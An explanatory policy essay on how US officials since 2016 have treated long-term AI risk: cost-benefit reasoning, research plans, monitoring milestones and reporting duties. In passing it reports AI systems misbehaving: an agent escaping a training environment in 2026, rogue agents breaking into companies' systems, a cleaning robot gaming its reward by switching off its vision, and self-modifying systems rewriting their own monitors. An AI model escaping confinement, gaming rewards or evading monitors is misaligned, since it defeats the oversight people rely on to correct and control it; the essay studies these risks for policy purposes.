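If a measure costs *C*, it might bring a benefit *B* if the fears are justified and a smaller benefit *b* if they are not. It is worth adopting in either case when *b* is greater than *C*, as with securing computers against intruders, and in neither case when *B* is less than *C*. The fears matter only when *C* lies between *b* and *B*. The measure is then worth its cost if *pB* + (1 − *p*)*b* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the probability that the fears are justified. For a measure that costs 1 and brings a benefit of 100 if they are justified and nothing otherwise, any probability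 above 1% is enough, so an official could think the danger very unlikely and still have good reason to act.

An official might have good reason to wait if a measure is quick to introduce and the danger gives plenty of warning. President Obama said he expected such a warning in a 2016 interview with Wired, which MIRI quoted. He said that General AI was still "a reasonably long way away" and that he had told his national security team to worry more about nearer threats. He thought it somewhat prudent to watch for benchmarks that would show General AI was approaching. If it came in "three decades, five decades", or ever, he expected a later generation to "see it coming and figure it out".

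The "same policies" claim is therefore wrong about any measure that is worth taking only if the fears are justified and that takes longer to prepare than the warning time allows. In 2016 few people were proposing such measures. Even MIRI mostly wanted research, which the committee also supported.

The subcommittee had noted that many people compared the promise of AI to that of mobile computing. Bill Hibbard, who had argued for public control of AI in his book *Super-Intelligent Machines* (2002), wrote in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016) that the right comparison was the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. Human brains are roughly equal in intelligence, but he expected artificial ones to vary as much as buildings and ships do. He argued that if people can buy larger brains and use them to earn more money, a few minds will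 become far more intelligent than the rest, and ordinary people will no longer understand the discussions in which policy is made.

Hibbard's forecast led him to a different policy. He wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system. He accepted that such openness could help criminals, and proposed that the government search for powerful AI systems as it already searched for nuclear and biological weapons. Some openness is useful even if AI stays narrow, and Hibbard gave the example of Volkswagen, which had hidden its cheating on emissions tests in secret software. But a worldwide search for dangerous AI would take years to organise and would make little sense for programs that only play Go.

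A November 2026 proposal is a harder test. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. AI companies would agree on a series of thresholds and have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that the first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do.

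OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the actual next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing blindly among ten words. Lower scores are better. Perplexity scores are easy to compare if everyone uses the same text, but they do not directly measure whether people can monitor a model.

Such limits would require large sacrifices. Altman and Brockman themselves credit AI with helping to find treatments and defend against cyberattacks, and a company at its limit would have to forgo whatever a more capable model could add. OpenAI said that it had already paused work on its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Most of the sacrifice would be wasted if the fears are unfounded,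 but almost any sacrifice could be worthwhile if they are justified.

They would also take a long time to prepare. Constantin noted that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Felten had seen at the World Wide Web Consortium how long companies can argue over a rule that costs them money, even after they agree on the technical format.

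The proposal therefore meets both conditions, so the committee's claim does not hold for it. Officials still need not have set a limit in 2016, when nobody knew what kind of system they would be limiting, but they could have started on the slow parts, such as deciding who would inspect whom. The monitoring the subcommittee recommended was a start, but the "same policies" claim gave officials no reason to go further.

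Anthropic announced two precautions on the same day. It was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and its security against theft. Better security is worth having whatever one thinks about superintelligence. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, Landymore reported. That second precaution makes sense mainly for people who worry about AI improving itself.

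### Do present risks prepare people for later ones?

The committee's advice to begin with existing problems had support inside the industry. The research lab X told the White House that it agreed with the list of research topics in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers at Google and elsewhere. The topics included how to keep a cleaning robot from covering up a mess instead of removing it, and how to keep a system reliable in surroundings unlike those it was trained in. X wanted the answers to make better products, but two of the paper's topics, reward hacking and scalable oversight, were also among the four that Bostrom had proposed because of superintelligence.

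Brockman shared the committee's view at the time. The Register (2016) reported that he thought that General AI could be "ten to a hundred years away" and that answering the questions researchers could already tackle would help with later ones. The low end of his range was 2026, the year he and Altman proposed their limits.

The lessons carry over only to the extent that a superintelligent system would fail in the same ways as existing ones. AAAI told the White House that losing control of an AI system was "no different" from losing control of any other autonomous system. If that is right, engineers can learn from accidents, as they have with aircraft, but otherwise Critch's warning against trial and error applies. OpenAI was able to pause its models after the escape in September 2026 and learn from what had happened, but engineers cannot do that with a system they can no longer stop.

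## The research and monitoring the reports proposed, and what followed

The officials who thought long-term risk should have little effect on policy still wanted some research on it and some warning if General AI came closer. They discussed safety research mainly in the research plan and warning signs in the policy report.

The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) has seven strategies. The task force wanted agencies to invest in long-term research, study how people and AI systems can work together, address AI's ethical, legal and social effects, make AI systems safe and secure, share data for training and testing, develop standards and benchmarks, and find out what workforce AI research needs.

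Strategy 4, on safety and security, starts with four sources of danger. The first is a complex environment, in which a system can meet more situations than anyone could test. If each of 50 features of a street scene can be present or absent, there are 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁵, and a simulator checking a million per second would need about 36 years to test them all. The second is emergent behaviour, since a system that keeps learning after its release may start to do things its designers never saw. The third is a misspecified goal, because it is hard to translate what people want into computer instructions. The fourth is human operators, who respond to a system in different ways, some of which may make it unsafe.

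The task force cited a Defense Department presentation on autonomous systems for this list, which applies to drones as much as to superintelligence. The list includes misspecified goals, which are central to fears about superintelligence and which Nate Soares of MIRI had warned OSTP about. The task force listed them as an ordinary engineering hazard.

The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan called for more research on how to explain AI decisions, earn users' trust, resist attacks, and verify and validate systems. Verification checks that a system meets its formal specification, while validation checks that it does what its users need. A system can pass verification and still fail validation if its goal was specified wrongly.

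### Two sentences on long-term safety

Strategy 4 ends with a paragraph on "long-term AI safety and value-alignment", which is two sentences long and has fewer than 100 words. The task force wrote that AI systems might eventually be capable of "recursive self-improvement", meaning that they would make substantial changes to their own software. It named four research topics that could help to keep such systems safe:

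- Self-monitoring. Part of the system would check that its behaviour still matched its designers' original goals. NASA already had software that learned how a spacecraft's equipment normally behaved and flagged anything unusual. The problem is harder when a system can rewrite its own code, because it might rewrite the monitor too.
- Confinement. Evaluators would stop a new system from getting out until they had finished testing it, for example by running it on computers with no outside connection.
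- Value learning. The system would infer what its users value or intend, as Bostrom had also proposed.
- Values that survive self-modification. Researchers would look for a way to build values into a system and prove that its changes to itself could not alter them.

The task force asked for proof, and there is good reason to want more than high confidence. If each change has a 99% chance of leaving the system's values intact, those values have about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of surviving 100 independent changes.

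But such proofs are hard to obtain. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of MIRI, had described one difficulty. By Löb's theorem, a consistent system of logic strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove that everything it proves is true. Suppose a program changes itself only if it can prove the new version safe, and the new version will act on whatever it can prove in the same logic. The old version would need a justification for relying on those future proofs, and the theorem rules out the obvious one.

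Like the rest of the plan, the paragraph has no budget, deadline or responsible agency. The chairs of the NITRD subcommittee wrote in their covering letter that agencies would continue to set priorities according to their own missions and budgets. An agency could therefore follow the plan without funding any of the four topics.

### The cleaning robot

The AI subcommittee used more down-to-earth examples in the policy report, taken from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, whose first author, Dario Amodei, had spoken at the Pittsburgh workshop. The paper's running example is a house-cleaning robot. The National Science and Technology Council reproduced the paper's list of five things that can go wrong.

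A cleaning robot might knock over a vase to clean faster, and its programmers cannot list everything it should leave alone. If they reward it for an environment free of messes, it might switch off its own vision so that it doesn't find any. It should put aside a stray phone but throw away a sweet wrapper, and it cannot keep asking people what belongs to them, so it has to learn from a few answers. It should try different ways of mopping without ever putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Habits it learned on a factory floor may be dangerous in an office.

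The subcommittee summed up the overall problem as how to give machines common sense. That description fits the robot that puts a wet mop in a socket better than the one that switches off its own vision. The first lacks information about electricity, but the second may have detected the dirty floor and found that switching off its vision was the easiest way to earn its reward. Teaching a robot more about the world would prevent the electrical accident but might also help it find better ways to earn the reward without cleaning.

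The subcommittee's own remedy was to make AI a mature branch of engineering. It said such fields usually start with talented amateurs who rely on intuition. Skilled practitioners then work out rules of thumb and make products for sale, and eventually trained professionals use rigorous methods based on well-established theory. Machine learning in 2016 was still "as much art as science". The subcommittee thought AI developers could learn from the people who build aircraft, bridges and power plants. These engineers know how to make a safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

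A high average score is not enough for such a case. The subcommittee cited a photo-captioning program that had labelled some close-up pictures of dark-skinned people "gorilla", although tests had shown it was accurate on most photos. It thought developers might have prevented this by specifically testing how the program labelled human faces.

The policy report contains a strict rule that developers should not deploy a system if they cannot justify their confidence that it is safe and controllable. In the much weaker Recommendation 19, the subcommittee asked AI professionals, safety professionals and their societies to "continue progress toward a mature field of AI safety engineering", and gave no federal agency a part in the work.

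### Later editions of the research plan

The first Trump administration kept the 2016 plan's two sentences on long-term safety when it updated the plan. It first asked the public what to change and received nearly 50 responses, but nobody asked it to remove any of the seven strategies. The National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019) reprinted the original text with minor edits and put new material in shaded boxes. It also added an eighth strategy, on partnerships with industry.

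In the new material on safety, officials asked for ways to evaluate and contain AI that would keep up with its growing capability. But most of the research programmes they listed, two at IARPA and one at DARPA, aimed to protect AI systems from attackers, who might, for example, corrupt the data a system learns from. The list shows which safety problems had attracted new programmes, but it covered only recent ones, so agencies may also have been spending money on the four topics of 2016.

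The Biden administration rewrote the passage. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* referred to the "existential risk" of developing artificial general intelligence, the more common name for General AI, "through self-modifying AI or other means". It added two other long-term risks. One was that AI might become so entangled with daily life that it caused large, unpredictable social or environmental problems. The other was specification gaming, another name for reward hacking. The plan concluded that these risks were difficult to quantify and needed more research.

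The passage no longer included the four research topics. Officials described the danger in stronger terms than in 2016 but gave researchers less guidance on how to reduce it. They were more specific about nearer-term problems. They asked how much testing is enough before deploying a system whose behaviour is partly random or hard to explain, and recommended work on formal methods, which use mathematics to establish what a program can and cannot do. Some of this work would also help with more advanced systems.

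In April 2025 the second Trump administration asked the public how to rewrite the 2023 edition. The new plan was to cover the next three to five years and secure the country's place as the "unrivaled world leader" in AI, according to NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025). Security and reliability research was still among the possible priorities, as ANSI's *Accelerate AI-Driven Innovation* (2025) noted. The White House's AI Action Plan, published that July and reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), again called for a new research plan. Its priorities for that research plan included interpretability, control and robustness, according to the encyclopedia article *AI Action Plan*. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model. Control researchers look for ways to keep a system within limits even if its goals are wrong,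 which is similar to the idea behind confinement in 2016.

The new research plan does not appear to have come out, so the 2023 edition is probably still the latest. Other documents have partly filled the gap. AI and quantum computing headed the White House's research priorities for fiscal year 2027, according to Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025). In August 2026 OSTP published the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), with an appendix that lists "interpretability and control" among twelve subfields of AI and autonomy. OSTP has promised more detailed strategies for each technology, according to The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* (2026). The inclusion of control is some evidence that the government takes the subject seriously, but the list, like the 2016 paragraph, commits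 no money.

### Three signs that General AI might be near

To get early warning of major advances, the AI subcommittee suggested repeating surveys of experts often enough to see their opinions change, running prediction markets, and watching trends in publications and patents. It saw particular value in milestones, achievements that might show a leap in AI's abilities or precede one. It did not want to depend on predicted dates, citing a review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, most of which had put General AI within the next 20 years.

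Three of the policy report's recommendations concern monitoring. In Recommendation 10, the subcommittee gave itself the job of following the field, keeping a list of milestones up to date and reporting regularly to senior officials. In Recommendation 11, it said the government should watch for milestones in other countries. In Recommendation 12, it asked companies to keep the government informed of their general progress and of how likely they were to reach milestones soon.

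Officials at the workshops had asked researchers how the government would know that General AI was approaching. The researchers gave three kinds of answers, each based on a different view of how General AI would come about.

Some researchers named a technical challenge, most often transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned from one task to another. The subcommittee's example was a model that, having learned to translate English into Spanish, could learn much more quickly to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian. The first strong evidence of such transfer came a month after the policy report. In *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), Johnson, Schuster, Le and colleagues trained a model to translate Portuguese into English and English into Spanish. It could then translate Portuguese into Spanish, although it had seen no examples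 of that pair. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3, which had learned only to predict text, could attempt many new tasks when given a few examples, without further training. Language models now do everything in the subcommittee's example, so this milestone has been passed.

Others expected the field's methods to merge, so that one method could do what had previously required several. This has largely happened too. The transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017 for translation, now also processes images and sound and controls robots. In *A Generalist Agent* (2022), Reed, Zolna, Parisotto and colleagues at DeepMind trained a single network on 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images and stacking blocks with a robot arm. It reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of them, which is far from mastery, but the milestone concerned the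 range of tasks one method could handle.

A third group expected Narrow AI to broaden gradually until one system could handle many loosely defined tasks. The subcommittee's example was a robot as good as a person at all routine housecleaning. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had not seen during training, but it made mistakes and did only a small part of the housework. AI has progressed much further on computer tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in March 2025 that the best model had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that took a skilled person about 50 minutes. That task length had been doubling roughly every seven months. At that pace, it would reach 400 minutes, nearly a full working day, by December 2026. The best models now often finish tasks that would take a person a day or more.

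By late 2026, AI had passed two of the three kinds of milestone and part of the third. This doesn't mean General AI has arrived, because each milestone is a sign of it only if the corresponding view of the path to General AI is right. Few people in 2016 would have expected a machine to prove famous theorems before it could reliably clean a bathroom. The scheme's larger weakness is that the subcommittee did not say what officials should do when AI reached a milestone, which limits the milestones' use as warnings.

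The subcommittee continued after its original charter ended. By 2019 it had become the operational arm of a new Select Committee on AI, made up of the heads of the main research agencies. That year the National Science and Technology Council gave it a list of duties that included maintaining the research plan but nothing about milestones. In 2023 the council again described it as watching for "the arrival of important technology milestones". Outsiders cannot easily judge how well it did this, because Recommendation 10 called for reports to senior officials but suggested only that the subcommittee consider informing the public.

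The government has done more visible work on foreign AI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, has published evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute also assessed the hacking ability of a third Chinese model, Kimi K3, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). This work is close to what Recommendation 11 proposed, but the Wilson Center found no public evidence of how agencies use the results.

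### What companies have to tell the government

Recommendation 12 relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that made reporting a legal duty under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. Companies had to report their plans to train any model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the results of its safety tests, and who held its weights (the numbers that training produces). They also had to report any computing cluster that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would reach the threshold for a model in 1,000,000 seconds, or less than twelve days.

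President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before the Commerce Department had finalized its proposed rule requiring quarterly reports.

In June 2026 Trump signed an order under which developers may voluntarily give the government early access to advanced models. Companies may have to allow for an access period of up to 30 days in their release plans, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). The National Security Agency is to run classified benchmarks. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) described the scheme as this administration's first direct involvement in evaluating such models before release. The order expressly disclaims any power to require a licence or permit for an AI model, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While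 Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026).

The Trump administration finished the details of its AI testing framework in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The tests concern hacking and came weeks after rogue AI agents broke into companies' systems, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026) that officials planned to exempt cheaper "open" models. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns* (2026).

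The 2023 order was closer to what the subcommittee had wanted. Officials would have learned of a large model while a company was still planning to train it, possibly months before release. Under the 2026 order, they may see a finished model a few weeks before the public does. That gives them time to fix some of the security holes the model can find, but little warning of what is coming next. A test of hacking ability also measures little of the broader progress the milestones were meant to track.

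The government can also intervene when an AI system alarms officials. In June 2026, it temporarily restricted foreigners' access to a new Anthropic system after the company's partners reported ways to get around its safeguards, according to the Wilson Center. Officials could act because someone had told them about the problem.

New York and California have passed binding laws on frontier models, the most capable ones. A bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) noted. California's law, as passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. They must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This requirement covers some dangers that appear before release, but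 it doesn't make developers report how fast AI is improving.

### Commercial secrecy

In 2016 most of the basic research in AI came from academics and from companies that regularly published their findings. The National Science and Technology Council warned that competition might push companies towards secrecy, which would make progress harder to monitor and could increase public concern.

OpenAI did become more secretive. In 2020 it published GPT-3's size and the amount of computation used to train it. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withheld both, along with details of the training data and method, citing competition and safety. Under the 2023 order, the amount of computation used to train a model also determined whether a company had to tell the government about it.

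Monitoring also has to be frequent, especially if progress speeds up. If some measure of ability doubles every seven months, it slightly more than triples in a year. At twice that pace it rises almost elevenfold, so an annual report would be badly out of date before the next one appeared.

A company can have a good reason for secrecy, since publishing a method for speeding up AI research could speed it up everywhere. But outsiders cannot check a company's account of its own progress without the evidence. Confidential reports to the government would avoid much of this problem. Neither Recommendation 12 nor the 2023 order called for companies to publish what they told officials. But since January 2025, no federal order has required AI companies to report their training plans.
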